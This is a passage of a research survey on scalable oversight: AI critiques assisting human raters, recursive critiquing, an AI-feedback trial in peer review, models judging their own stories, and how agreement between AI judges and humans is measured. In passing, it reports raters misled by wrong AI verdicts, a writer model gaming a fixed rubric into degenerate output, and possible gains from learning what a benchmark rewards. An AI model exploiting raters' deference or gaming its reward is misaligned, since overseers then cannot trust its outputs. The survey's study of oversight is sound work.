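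The same problem affects training. If raters read a model's critiques before they label data for the next model, flaws that the critic tends to mention will count for more, and flaws it tends to miss may count for less. Saunders and colleagues describe the increase from 54% to 78% in the 2022 experiment as the result of using models to make their raters more careful. That is plausible, but some of the increase could have come from the critic reinforcing the raters' habits, because it had been trained on critiques by the same group.

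### Does help save time?

Other evidence on speed looks more encouraging. In *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation*, Zouhar, Kocmi and Sachan (2024) studied annotators who mark errors in a translation and then score it. When an AI had already marked likely errors, the time per marked error fell from 71 to 31 seconds, and the researchers report that annotation quality stayed the same. They also found little automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output uncritically.

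The difference may arise partly because a translator can quickly check a marked phrase against the original, whereas deciding which of 20 themes a conversation touches on takes more interpretation. But time per error is also a generous measure, because it falls whenever annotators mark more errors in the same time. With the 2022 critiques, it fell from about 8.5 minutes per flaw without help to 4.8 minutes with eight critiques, although raters spent just as long on each summary.

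### Evidence helps more safely than verdicts

A critique usually points to part of the text and claims that something is wrong there. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, separated these two kinds of help in a fact-checking experiment at Google DeepMind. Raters judged whether sentences written by the company's Gemini models were accurate, and high-quality human raters supplied the reference labels. Facts can be looked up, so this task comes closer to having an answer key than rating summaries does.

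The AI assistant searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about each claim, and gave a verdict with a confidence level. The researchers showed different parts of this output to different groups. They focused on the 280 sentences the assistant was least confident about. Its verdicts on these were right only 60.5% of the time, so raters had good reason not to follow it blindly.

| What raters saw | Accuracy when the AI's verdict was right | Accuracy when the AI's verdict was wrong |
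|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% (no significant change) |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdict | 86% | Significantly worse than with no help |
| Two opposing cases, as in a debate | No significant change | No significant change |

Only the search results with quoted evidence significantly improved accuracy overall. The AI's reasoning and verdicts helped raters most when the AI was right but misled them when it was wrong, despite several on-screen warnings, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. Raters who saw opposing cases did no better or worse than those who worked alone, and Jain and colleagues suggest that raters may have ignored the cases they saw.

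The benefit also depended on the raters' experience. In a later round with the same pool of raters, unassisted accuracy on the full set of 1,918 sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. Quoted evidence no longer made a significant difference on the difficult sentences, and the full output with verdict and confidence made raters significantly less accurate.

For summaries, this suggests showing raters the relevant sentence of the passage and letting them draw their own conclusion. The 2022 experiment did the opposite in one respect by giving raters a validity score with every critique. Saunders and colleagues did not report a version without the scores, but they also tried adding quotations from the passage or summary. The quotations saved raters a little under a minute but did not affect the number of flaws they found, and highlighting the words that a critique shared with the text saved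 almost as much time. Raters still saw the critiques, so this did not test quotations alone.

### Can people judge critiques of critiques?

If a critique is hard to evaluate, another critic could criticise it. Wen, Lou and colleagues propose in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025) that each further step should be easier to judge than the one before, just as judging an answer can be easier than writing one. A person who can't check a long proof may still be able to decide which of two reviewers has found a real mistake in it.

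The researchers tested this with 32 graduates and 64 multiple-choice questions for each of five tasks. One person answered a question and explained the answer. Another read two such answers, criticised them and gave a final answer. A third read the two answers and two critiques of them, criticised the critiques and gave a final answer. Each step took more human work than the last, so for comparison the researchers also took majority votes among answers or critiques, using about as much total effort as one critique of critiques.

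| Task | One answer | Vote among answers | Vote among critiques | Critique of critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English reading | 49.1% | 55.8% | 60.8% | 60.9% |
| Chinese reading | 71.6% | 79.7% | 84.4% | 84.4% |
| Mathematics | 66.3% | 81.8% | 86.6% | 90.6% |
| Figure puzzles | 65.0% | 78.1% | 77.1% | 79.7% |
| Civil service exam | 69.7% | 83.6% | 84.9% | 85.9% |

The critique of critiques beats a single answer by a wide margin, but comparing it with the votes is fairer. It leads a vote among critiques by at most four percentage points, or between two and three questions out of 64, and has no lead on Chinese reading. The results favour criticism over repeated answering, but they are weak evidence that the second level of criticism adds anything to the first. The researchers tried a third level on two of the tasks, and it led a vote among second-level critiques by 4.2 points in English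 and 2.6 in mathematics.

Wen and colleagues also had people judge answers and critiques by two Qwen models on harder questions, where the models were more accurate than the people. On an English test, people answered 34.4% of questions correctly alone and 67.2% after reading two answers by the larger model. But the model's answers were right 65.6% of the time, so people got about one more question right than they would have by trusting the model. Across all levels, people were more accurate than the AI material they were judging in 10 of 12 comparisons, by at most 8.6 points. People were less accurate at the third level than at the second in three of the four combinations of model and test.

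All of these tasks have answer keys. Even the reading tests, which are based on passages as summarization is, have one correct option per question. A critic can therefore help by eliminating wrong options, and everyone is looking for the same answer. None of the human experiments includes a task where the quality of an answer is a matter of judgement, so they can't show whether the method would work for summaries or essays.

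There is some reason to doubt that it would. If critiques of summaries were much easier to judge than the summaries themselves, we would expect people to agree more about the critiques, but the raters in the 2022 research did not. Suppose one critic objects that the cricket summary from section 1 omits the winner, and a second replies that nobody asked who won. The exchange clarifies the dispute, but the reader still has to decide what a good summary should include.

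### A field trial in peer review

Peer review allows a large test of AI critiques on a task with no answer key. Reviewers write down a paper's weaknesses, so an AI that comments on their reviews is criticising a critique. In *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?*, Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised trial of such a system at ICLR 2025, a major machine-learning conference. The trial covered 44,831 reviews of 11,553 papers, with about half of the reviews randomly selected for feedback.

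The system, built on Claude Sonnet 3.5, checked reviews for vague criticism, questions that the paper already answered, and unprofessional remarks. About an hour after a reviewer submitted a review, it sent private suggestions that the reviewer could ignore. In one case, a reviewer asked how a method performed on Llama. The system replied that the paper already seemed to report results for Llama 2, and the reviewer changed the question to ask about Llama 3 with a particular dataset.

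The AI system in this trial could point out a reviewer's misunderstanding only if it was certain and could quote the paper, so it rarely did. Far more often, it asked reviewers to make vague comments more specific. The designers also kept it from suggesting new weaknesses. The trial therefore shows whether AI can help people express their criticisms, but provides little evidence on whether it can help them find flaws.

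Reviewers revised 26.6% of the reviews that received feedback, compared with 9.4% in the control group. Being selected for feedback lengthened reviews by an average of 14 words, counting reviews that were left unchanged. Authors' replies were about 6% longer, and reviewers' responses to them were about 5.5% longer. Average scores did not change significantly. Papers with at least one selected review were accepted 32.3% of the time, compared with 30.8% for papers with none, a difference that could be due to chance.

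Thakkar and colleagues also showed reviews before and after revision to two AI researchers, who preferred the revised version in 89 of 100 cases without knowing which was which. The comparison did not check whether the revised criticisms were more often correct. It is good evidence that the revisions were clearer, but only for the sampled cases, which came from reviewers who had adopted more than 60% of the suggestions they received. The revised reviews were also usually longer, and Thakkar and colleagues cite evidence that people who evaluate reviews are strongly biased by length.

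It would be difficult to check whether AI critiques help peer reviewers find real flaws. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (Wang, Spinde and colleagues, 2026) argues that there is no generally accepted standard for a good review, and that reviewers can't know at the time whether their judgements of a paper's novelty or importance are right. Technical errors are easier to verify, so researchers could plant some in papers and count how many of them reviewers find with and without AI critiques.

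More recent work has mostly measured people's opinions of AI critiques. The AAAI conference added AI-written reviews to its 2026 review process and received 5,834 survey responses from authors, reviewers and organisers. Respondents preferred the AI reviews to human ones on several criteria, including technical accuracy (*AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*, 2026). But readers can prefer a review that lists more technical errors without checking whether all of them are real. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) still lists as an open question whether reviewers catch an AI's errors or pass them on. For summaries and essays, no trial from 2025 or 2026 appears to have shown raters AI critiques and then checked their judgements against known flaws.

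## Do the gaps appear for creative writing and helpful answers?

Raters who disagree about a summary can check the original passage, but a short story has no source text to check, and the best advice depends on who is asking for it. Researchers have still measured a GD gap on stories, though they used an AI model instead of human raters.

### Facts, computations and taste

Davidson and colleagues divide generation-verification gaps into factual, computational and aesthetic kinds. These differ in how well researchers can measure success and in whether they can trace the ability to particular training data.

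| Kind of gap | Example | Objective measure of success | Traceable to training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | Naming France's capital, or confirming that it is Paris | Yes | Yes |
| Computational | Solving a problem, or checking a solution | Yes | With difficulty, because the ability draws on many scattered examples |
| Aesthetic | Writing a moving story, or recognising one | No | Presumably harder still |

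Davidson and colleagues studied the factual kind because they could control what the models had read. They invented facts, such as that Hoibalbali cures a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari, and trained eight open models on paraphrases. The models learned to recognise a correct answer before they could produce it. Later training on unrelated facts damaged recognition less than recall. When the researchers changed a fact, the models began to give the new answer but still accepted the old one.

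This experiment seems very hard to run on taste, because nobody knows which texts taught a model to recognise a good ending, and no agreed score would show when it had learned. For the aesthetic gap, Davidson and colleagues rely on a comparison with human taste and on earlier evidence that models can prefer a stronger model's outputs to their own without being able to match them.

### Choosing the best of a model's own stories

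Motwani and colleagues tried to measure an aesthetic gap directly, on short fiction. As defined in section 1, the gap is self-verification ability minus generative ability. Here, self-verification ability is the average quality of the story that a model ranks first among N of its own, and generative ability is the average quality of a single story. To rank the stories, the model compares every pair and picks the story with the most wins. This takes N(N − 1)/2 comparisons, or 28 for eight stories.

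OpenAI's GPT-5.2 then compared the chosen story with five others that the same model had written for the prompt, which were not among the drafts. A win rate of 50% would mean no gap. Without ties, a perfect judge's pick from N drafts would win N/(N + 1) of the time, or 89% for eight drafts.

For both models tested, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, the win rate was above 50% with two or more drafts and rose with the number of drafts. In the 2022 research, by contrast, choosing summaries by critique may have worked less well with eight drafts than with four. Comparing each story with all the others probably helps, since one mistaken verdict is then unlikely to decide the outcome.

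The gap was larger for the 8B model at every N. The larger model may judge stories better, or its drafts may vary more in quality, in which case the same judge would improve the result more by choosing among them.

### Training a writer on its own verdicts

If a model can pick out its better stories, its judgments can be used to train it. Motwani and colleagues had Qwen3-4B write eight stories per prompt. A frozen copy of the original model then compared each pair of stories on a single criterion. A story's reward was the share of the other seven that it beat, and training made highly rewarded stories more likely.

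The 13 criteria were added one at a time, every 100 training steps, with originality last. The newest criterion always counted for half of the reward, and the older ones split the other half equally. For example, when character depth was added as the third criterion, it counted for 1/2, while following the prompt and having a coherent plot counted for 1/4 each.

The researchers give a mathematical reason for judging one criterion at a time. Suppose an overall verdict weighs 13 criteria equally and the two stories are close in quality. The verdict then carries only about 1/13², or 1/169, as much information about originality as a comparison on originality alone. A story may win overall because of its plot, and the verdict doesn't show which of the model's choices led to the reward.

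The usual alternative is a fixed rubric, in which a judge scores each story on all the criteria at once. Trained this way, the model learned to earn almost the maximum reward, but its stories' win rate against the original model's soon stopped improving. The stories became more repetitive, and some contained stray strings of symbols mid-sentence.

Models trained on one criterion each for 200 steps kept improving on that criterion, but their overall story quality peaked at around step 100 and then fell. The researchers therefore add a new criterion at that point.

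The table separates the method's two parts, which are comparing stories in pairs and adding criteria gradually. The fiction column gives the win rate against the original model on the FictionBench benchmark, with GPT-5.2 as the judge. The other columns give the gain on HealthBench, a collection of health conversations, and on its subset whose grading criteria several medical professionals validated.

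| Training signal | Fiction win rate | HealthBench gain | Gain on validated subset |
|---|---|---|---|
| All criteria at once, scored singly | 57.5% | 8.3% | 7.5% |
| All criteria at once, compared in pairs | 69.6% | Not reported | Not reported |
| Criteria added gradually, scored singly | 55.7% | 13.4% | 23.9% |
| Criteria added gradually, compared in pairs | 73.9% | 14.6% | 25.4% |

On fiction, most of the improvement came from comparing stories in pairs. Adding the criteria gradually contributed about four points, which is not much for a benchmark with 40 pairs of stories per run. The order of the criteria doesn't seem to matter either, since three random orders gave win rates between 73.9% and 81.0%. The gradual schedule may be more valuable for keeping the stories varied, which allows training to continue for longer.

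On health questions the pattern reversed, and the gradual schedule accounted for most of the improvement. Motwani and colleagues suggest this is because health criteria are easier to check. A judge can score fairly reliably whether an answer lists a treatment's side effects, but it is easier to judge whether a plot is clear with another story for comparison.

### How far this extends to helpful answers

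The HealthBench result is evidence that a small model's own verdicts can improve its answers to users. It is weaker evidence of a gap, because the researchers did not test whether the model could pick the best of several health answers. They also drew their 13 health criteria partly from HealthBench's grading rubrics, so some of the gain may come from the model learning what the test rewards.

Answers to health questions are also unusually easy to check, since they can involve facts such as a list of side effects. These results may not carry over to requests for help with wording an apology or planning a difficult conversation.

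There is better evidence that models can tell good chatbot answers from worse ones. In the study of judges' reasons in section 4, two judges matched human preferences in about three-quarters of comparisons on HelpSteer3. But the judges were not choosing among their own answers, so the figure measures how well they discriminate, not whether they discriminate better than they generate.

### What human readers confirmed

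The main weakness of the fiction experiment is that GPT-5.2 supplied the reference label for the gap. No person compared the stories a model chose with the ones it rejected. The result therefore shows that a small Qwen model's choices tend to match GPT-5.2's, but not that the small model can pick the stories readers prefer.

Three professionals with creative writing experience each compared 500 pairs of stories without knowing which story came from the trained model and which from the original. They preferred the trained model's story 70.5% of the time. All three agreed on 70.8% of the pairs, with a kappa of 0.55. The researchers found no sign that the readers simply favoured longer stories.

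This is indirect evidence of a gap by human standards. Motwani and colleagues prove that, in an idealised version of their training, a small step raises average quality by roughly

(step size / 2) × gap

where the gap is the one for N = 2. If the model's verdicts had been unrelated to what readers value, training on them should not have produced stories that readers preferred. However, the verdicts in training followed criteria that people had supplied, so the result says more about guided judgement than about the model's own taste.

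The human comparison can't confirm that the gap grows with N or with model size. It also didn't include stories from a model trained on a fixed rubric, so the claim that the new method is better than training on a fixed rubric still depends on AI judges, which did not fully agree. On another writing benchmark, Claude 4.5 Opus preferred the trained model's story in 59.2% of direct comparisons, but when it scored stories one at a time, it gave the trained model 40.0 out of 100 and the original 40.8.

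Readers also preferred the trained stories more strongly overall than on any of the six qualities they judged, where preference ranged from 61.5% for coherence to 66.5% for creativity. Small advantages on each quality may add up to a larger overall preference. Readers may also have responded to something the six qualities leave out, as the research on articulability in section 4 would suggest.

### Can models tell good writing from bad?

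A GD gap requires a judge that is better than chance. *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025) tests how well models judge creative writing against human labels. It contains 2,480 pairs of human-written stories from a Reddit forum where users write to a shared prompt. The story with more upvotes counts as the better one.

Upvotes are a crude label, so the researchers filtered the story pairs. Both stories needed at least 10 upvotes, with a clear difference between them, and the winner had to be the one posted later, so that it hadn't won by having more time to collect votes. In 65% of the remaining pairs, the winner was also the longer story, so a judge could have scored 65% by always choosing the longer one. The researchers therefore removed pairs until length did not predict the winner.

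Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model without special training, matched the votes on 73% of the balanced pairs. Small open models matched 56% to 60%. Reward models trained on 43,827 other pairs reached 78%, though they were far smaller than the leading chatbots. These are 2025 models, but the comparison suggests that training can teach a judge something about readers' taste that general-purpose judges don't use.

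When Fein and colleagues trained a judge to write out its reasoning before its verdict, its accuracy fell to 72%. This could reflect a CD gap, since some of what makes a story popular may be hard to put into words. But the judge had learned its reasoning by imitating GPT-4.1, so poor examples could also explain the drop.

Fein and colleagues also ran a test with human readers. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o wrote 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, a trained reward model picked the best and the worst, and 46 people compared them. The researchers report that the readers consistently agreed with the reward model. This suggests that a model's drafts differ in ways that readers notice, which is necessary for choosing among them to be useful. It isn't a GD gap, because the judge was not the writer and the best and worst of 64 stories should be easy to tell apart.

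### When the obvious differences are gone

A judge might do well on such tests by spotting clumsy or confused writing. To test judges without those clues, Ying, Li, Qu and colleagues (2025) built WritingPreferenceBench, a benchmark of 1,800 pairs of AI-written texts in English and Chinese, described in *Beyond Correctness*. They filtered out texts with serious grammatical errors, factual mistakes or failures to follow the prompt, and pairs with large differences in length. Trained annotators scored each text from 0 to 3 for creative quality, and the researchers kept a pair if at least two of three annotators preferred the same text and the scores differed by at least one point.

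Fourteen general-purpose models chose the annotators' favourite only 53.9% of the time on average. The best on English, Doubao-1.5-Pro, reached 68.7%, and OpenAI's o3 scored 48.1%. People may not be able to score perfectly either, since one annotator in three could disagree with a label.

Training again made a large difference, but not reliably. The headline result of 81.8% is the English score of the best of three reward models that reason before they decide. The other two scored 56.8% and 62.5%. Reward models that give a score without reasoning averaged 52.7%, but that average may be unreliable, because two of the four have identical English results in seven of the eight genres, which looks like a copying error.

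Reasoning alone doesn't seem to make judges better. Among the general-purpose judges, the reasoning models did no better than the others, and in LitBench, reasoning made a trained judge worse. What a judge has learned to look for probably matters more than whether it explains its verdict.

The results were strangest on English scripts, where 13 of the 14 general-purpose models picked the annotators' favourite less than half the time, and some did so in only 17% of pairs. There seem to have been only 23 scripts, judging by the percentages, but random guessing would rarely produce errors this one-sided. The models apparently had a common preference that the annotators did not share. If a model used such judgments to choose among its own scripts, the GD gap would be negative.

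### Is GPT-5.2 a good enough referee?

In *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested several judges on 526 pairs from WritingPreferenceBench. GPT-5.2 matched the human labels on 52.7% of the pairs, which is hard to distinguish from chance, and on 57.2% when it had a rubric. The much smaller Qwen3-32B reached 63.9%.

These figures look bad for GPT-5.2, which scored the fiction gap, but they don't by themselves explain the 73.9% win rate it gave the trained writer on FictionBench. If GPT-5.2 picked the human favourite only 57.2% of the time, and its mistakes were unrelated to which model wrote the story, a writer that people prefer 70.5% of the time would win only 0.705 × 0.572 + 0.295 × 0.428 = 53% of its comparisons.

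Some prompts differed between the two tests, so the comparison is rough, but the difference is still large enough to matter. Stories by a 4-billion-parameter model and its trained successor probably differ more obviously than the carefully matched pairs in WritingPreferenceBench, so GPT-5.2 would judge them more accurately. GPT-5.2 may also have favored the trained model's style.

How to read the gap depends on which of these matters more. As in section 2, random mistakes by the referee could shrink a gap but not create one, whereas a taste that Qwen and GPT-5.2 share, and readers don't, could create one. A general preference for AI prose, of the kind discussed in section 3, would cancel out because the same model wrote all the stories, but a shared liking for, say, ornate metaphors would not. A fairly inexpensive way to settle the question would be to show people the chosen story beside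 a random one from the same model.

### Following instructions and writing well

Judges who seem to be assessing literary quality may partly be checking whether the writer followed instructions. In *The Effects of Incremental Instruction Delivery on Language-Model Creative Writing*, Singh, Eyasir and colleagues (2026) used prompts with many explicit requirements. One prompt was for a second-person story about an android on a spaceship. The story had to include the phrase "cold silicon dawn" and end with the opening of a hidden room. A judge can check each of these requirements without deciding how good the story is.

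The main experiment compared models that received all the requirements at once with models that received them one at a time. In a smaller test, human readers and an AI judge compared 30 pairs of the resulting stories, once for following the requirements and once for creative quality.

| Question | Pairs on which the judge matched the reader | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Which story follows the constraints better? | 63.3% (19 of 30) | 0.54 |
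| Which story is better creative writing? | 40.0% (12 of 30) | 0.08 |

Ties were allowed, so 40% is not necessarily worse than guessing, which would be right about a third of the time if all three outcomes were equally common. Agreement on creative quality was barely above chance as measured by the kappa, which here counts large disagreements more heavily than small ones.

With 30 pairs, a difference of seven could be luck. Only one person rated each pair, so the low figure may also reflect that person's taste. Inconsistency in the judge is a less likely explanation, because when the researchers swapped the order of the stories, it chose the same story in 83.3% of pairs for creative quality and 76.7% for constraints. Its choices on creative quality were fairly stable but often differed from the human rater's.

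In another part of the study, three people rated 100 stories from 1 to 5 and barely agreed on originality (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.04), but the AI scores still correlated with their average ratings at 0.44 for originality and 0.63 for structure. The standard used to evaluate a judge therefore matters, because its scores can follow the average reader's moderately well and still often differ from any one reader's.

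### Judging research proposals

Research proposals are another kind of writing that has no answer key. In *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), models compared two proposals for AI safety research and tried to predict which one experienced researchers would prefer. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals. Ten researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and revised their scores.

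The discussion was needed because, before it, a researcher's preference matched that of others who had read the same proposals only 53% of the time. Agreement rose to 68% among preferences that researchers held with strong confidence after discussion. Baig and colleagues then kept only pairs on which the confident researcher's scores differed by at least two points, and limited how often each proposal could appear. This left 92 pairs, and they estimate that another researcher would agree with the label on these pairs 77% of the time.

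The best model, Claude Fable 5, scored 60%. The others, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were at the frontier on general tests of AI agents, scored within the range that guessing could produce. With only 92 pairs, each score is uncertain by about ten points in either direction, so even the best result is only narrowly above chance. The models did score lower than humans, but on pairs that the benchmark's makers selected for being clear to people. On the unfiltered pairs, researchers would also have had trouble doing better than chance.

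Opus 4.6, which wrote the proposals, was among the models that did no better than chance. Measured against human preferences, it therefore showed no clear GD gap on this task, although the test was small and could have missed a modest gap.

The models' mistakes resemble those on creative writing. The researchers and the models had the same instructions not to dwell on how well a proposal answered its question. But when both proposals answered the same question, the models' explanations suggested that fit to the question drove 42% of their predictions. Removing the question improved accuracy on those pairs by 17 percentage points, though there were only 18 of them. Fable 5 scored 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. Choosing among drafts for a single prompt, which a GD gap measures, seems to be the harder task.

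Fable 5 improved with more computation, from 48% at its lowest effort setting to 60% at its highest, but the other models did not consistently improve. A commenter on the forum LessWrong objected that the researchers in *TASTE* spent too little time on each proposal, about ten minutes by the commenter's estimate, and that the models wrote too little and could not search the web.

A model that fails to predict what experts prefer may still have good research judgement, because the experts may be wrong about which project would succeed. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) scored a related skill by results instead. Models designed a series of machine-learning experiments, a separate AI agent carried them out, and the final systems were tested on held-out data. Claude Opus 5.5 did better than the best of the human experts, reaching a comparable result in less than half the computing time,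 though estimates of its advantage range from 1.15 to 4.37 times.

The two tests measure different things. An experimenter in TasteVal gets quick feedback and can change course, while a judge in TASTE must choose between two proposals that nobody has tried. Researchers would have to carry out both proposals to show whether the models or the experts had chosen better.

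## What does it show when an AI judge agrees with human raters?

Figures such as the 73% on LitBench and the 60% on TASTE come from agreement studies, the most common way to test an AI judge. Researchers have people rate or compare a set of texts, have a model do the same, and count how often the verdicts match. The match rate measures discrimination, usually on other systems' texts. It doesn't measure a gap, because the study doesn't test how well the judge writes or whether it can explain its verdicts.

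### The claim that models judge as well as people

In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), Zheng, Chiang and colleagues tested whether a model could substitute for human raters of chatbots. They wrote MT-Bench, a set of 80 questions with one follow-up each, in categories from writing and role-play to mathematics and coding. Six models answered the questions, including GPT-4 and the much weaker LLaMA-13B. Then 58 people, mostly graduate students, compared pairs of answers and cast about 3,000 votes. GPT-4 also compared the answers. The researchers showed it each pair in both orders and counted a tie if its preference changed.

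| Answers compared | Two people agree | GPT-4 and a person agree | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| First question, ties included | 63% | 66% | 33% |
| First question, ties excluded | 81% | 85% | 50% |
| Follow-up, ties included | 67% | 66% | 33% |
| Follow-up, ties excluded | 82% | 85% | 50% |

Zheng and colleagues concluded that GPT-4 agreed with human preferences as well as people agree with one another. The claim that models judge at a human level comes from this conclusion.

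The averages cover both easy and hard comparisons. GPT-4 agreed with people about 70% of the time when the two chatbots were similarly good and nearly 100% of the time when one was far better. Drafts by a single model tend to be close in quality, so the 70% figure is more relevant to a GD gap. The averages also include tasks with an answer key. Swapping the order of the two answers left the verdict unchanged on 86% of mathematics and coding questions, but on only 42% of writing questions.

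When a person disagreed with GPT-4, the researchers showed that person its judgement. People called the judgement reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their vote in 34%. GPT-4 may have noticed things they had missed, or they may have deferred to it. The same doubt arose about the annotators in section 5.

### Beating human agreement without better judgement

If 70% of raters prefer text A to text B, a judge that always chooses A agrees with a random rater 70% of the time. Two random raters both choose A in 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of cases and both choose B in 0.3 × 0.3 = 9%, so they agree 58% of the time. The judge's agreement rate is 12 percentage points higher than the raters' rate with each other, even though the judge has detected nothing that most raters missed.

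More generally, if a share p of raters prefers the more popular text, a judge that always chooses it has a lead of:

p − [p² + (1 − p)²] = (2p − 1)(1 − p)

The lead is zero when raters are unanimous or evenly split, and it peaks at 12.5 points when three-quarters of them prefer the same text. The judge leads because it always sides with the majority, while a random rater sometimes doesn't. Raters can gain part of this advantage by voting. A majority of three raters would choose A 78% of the time and agree with a fourth rater about 61% of the time, compared with 58% for two individual raters.

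Zheng and colleagues point out this problem in an appendix. If three people vote A, A and B, only one of the three pairs agrees, but a judge that votes A agrees with two of the three people. They therefore also compared GPT-4 with the majority of human votes. On first questions without ties, GPT-4 matched the majority 85% of the time and individual people matched it 90%. This comparison favours the people, though, because each person's own vote counts towards the majority.

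### Judges look best where people disagree

In *Beyond correlation*, Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2024) sorted texts by how much their human raters agreed. One collection was SummEval, the news summaries from section 4, each rated by three experts. The table shows agreement on coherence, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, with Mistral Large 2 as the judge.

| Summaries | Share of collection | Experts with one another | Judge with the experts' median |
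|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| All three experts gave the same rating | 12% | 1.00 | 0.35 |
| Fewer than 60% of ratings matched the median | 21% | 0.19 | 0.55 |

The judge looks almost as good as an expert over the whole collection, but much better than an expert on disputed summaries and much worse on undisputed ones. Elangovan and colleagues found similar patterns in the MT-Bench votes, although some of their groups contained fewer than 20 comparisons. They conclude that disputed items can create the illusion that a judge approximates the human majority.

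Random labels can agree with human raters more often than the raters agree with each other. If two people disagree on every yes-or-no question in a set, a coin toss always matches one of them, so it agrees with each person about half the time.

Sorting also distorts the comparison on the undisputed summaries. The experts score 1.00 there only because the researchers picked summaries on which the experts agreed. A fourth expert would probably have scored below 1.00 too, so the judge's 0.35 looks worse than it should.

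### A matched human baseline

He, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, tried to remove these distortions. They reanalysed three earlier studies of AI judges in software engineering, using the judge that each study had found best:

- GPT-4-turbo rated 1,163 short descriptions of what a piece of code does. Three people rated each one for content, conciseness and fluency.
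- GPT-4 rated 400 commit messages, the notes in which programmers describe a change to a program. Six people rated how well each message explained what had changed and why.
- Mistral Large rated the readability of 124 pieces of code, which nine students had also rated.

Such studies usually compare a judge's agreement with the pooled label (here, the median rating) to the raters' agreement with one another. The difference is the raw gap:

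raw gap = agreement among raters − judge's agreement with the pooled label

This is unfair to the raters. A median smooths out individual quirks, so the judge has a steadier target than a person whose ratings are compared with those of one colleague at a time. He and colleagues therefore left out each rater in turn and compared that person's ratings with the median of the others:

matched gap = left-out rater's agreement with the others' median − judge's agreement with the pooled label

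A positive gap means that people did better. The table shows the agreement scores (alpha) behind both gaps.

| What was rated | Among raters | Judge with pooled label | Left-out rater with the others' median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code summaries, content (Java) | 0.81 | 0.58 | 0.84 |
| Code summaries, content (Python) | 0.69 | 0.63 | 0.75 |
| Commit messages, what changed | 0.57 | 0.41 | 0.65 |
| Commit messages, why it changed | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
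| Code readability | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.40 |

In the usual comparison, the AI judges do better than people at rating readability and explanations of why a program changed. They do worse than the matched baseline on both, and on the other seven combinations of task, criterion and programming language, though the gap is only 0.03 for the "why" ratings and could be due to chance for readability.

The choice of baseline also matters for disputed texts. Half of the commit messages had "why" ratings that spanned at least two points on a five-point scale. On these messages, GPT-4's agreement with the pooled label was 0.63, while agreement among raters was 0.40. But left-out raters reached 0.57, and the difference between them and GPT-4 was not statistically significant.

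A matched baseline only partly solves the problem, because the same ratings decide which texts count as disputed and how well people score on them. For commit messages, He and colleagues let three raters decide which messages were disputed and used the other three for the comparison. GPT-4's lead on the "why" ratings then shrank to 0.03.

The code summaries had too few raters for this, so the researchers scored one human rater as if that person were an AI judge and used the other two raters to determine which summaries were disputed. On content, this person appeared to beat human agreement by 0.48 in Java and 0.39 in Python. GPT-4-turbo's lead on the same summaries was only 0.26 and 0.30. An apparently superhuman score on disputed texts can therefore come from how researchers select the texts.

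### Did newer models do better?

He and colleagues also tested Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, along with two systems that combine ratings from several AI agents. Each of the five agreed with the pooled labels more closely than the original judges did on at most four of the nine combinations. On commit messages, the three frontier models were better than GPT-4 at rating descriptions of what had changed (0.45 to 0.54, against 0.41) but worse at rating explanations of why (0.60 to 0.64, against 0.75).

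This comparison somewhat favors the older judges. The original studies had selected each older judge as the best of several on the same data, and the newer models had to use prompts chosen for the older ones. The test also predates the strongest models of late 2026. It is reasonable evidence that a more capable model does not automatically match human raters better, but weak evidence that newer models cannot do better with suitable prompts.

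CodeVisionary, a multi-agent system, scored 0.52 on readability, above the human baseline of 0.40, and this lead was statistically significant in one of the researchers' checks. But the nine student raters barely agreed on what was readable, so a system can outscore a typical student by predicting the group's average judgment.

### From code summaries to prose

The matched baseline and its controls address distortions that can arise with any text, including commit messages and poems. Whether people still do better after these corrections has to be tested for each kind of text.

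Raters assess both code summaries and news summaries for completeness, concision and fluency. But judging code summaries requires understanding code, and raters can settle many disputes about content by checking the code. He and colleagues warn that their findings may not extend beyond the three benchmarks.

*Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) reports figures for news summaries that allow a similar comparison. The judge was Qwen2.5-32B, a mid-sized open model. The table shows correlations with the average SummEval expert rating, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 means no relationship.

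| Criterion | Judge with all three experts | One expert with the other two |
|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.57 | 0.72 |
| Consistency with the source | 0.61 | 0.93 |
| Fluency | 0.43 | 0.79 |
| Relevance | 0.59 | 0.60 |

The experts are clearly ahead of the judge on three criteria and level with it on relevance. This supports the software results, but the experts saw one another's first ratings before giving their final ones, which probably made them agree more. A stronger judge might also do better. The best model on TASTE also scored below the estimate for another researcher. The fiction benchmarks in section 6 compared judges with votes or majority labels and don't provide a matched baseline.

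### Agreement with which people?

Narayanan mainly wanted to know whether the choice of raters matters. Five crowdworkers had rated the same 1,600 SummEval summaries as the experts, following the same instructions. The judge's scores correlated with the experts' ratings at 0.43 to 0.61, depending on the criterion, but with the crowdworkers' ratings at only 0.03 to 0.07.

The crowdworkers agreed with one another too much to have been clicking at random. A single crowdworker's ratings had a correlation of about 0.62 with the average of the other four. But they were measuring something different. Their ratings depended partly on which article a summary came from, and hardly at all on which system had written it. The experts did no better than the judge at predicting the crowd's ratings.

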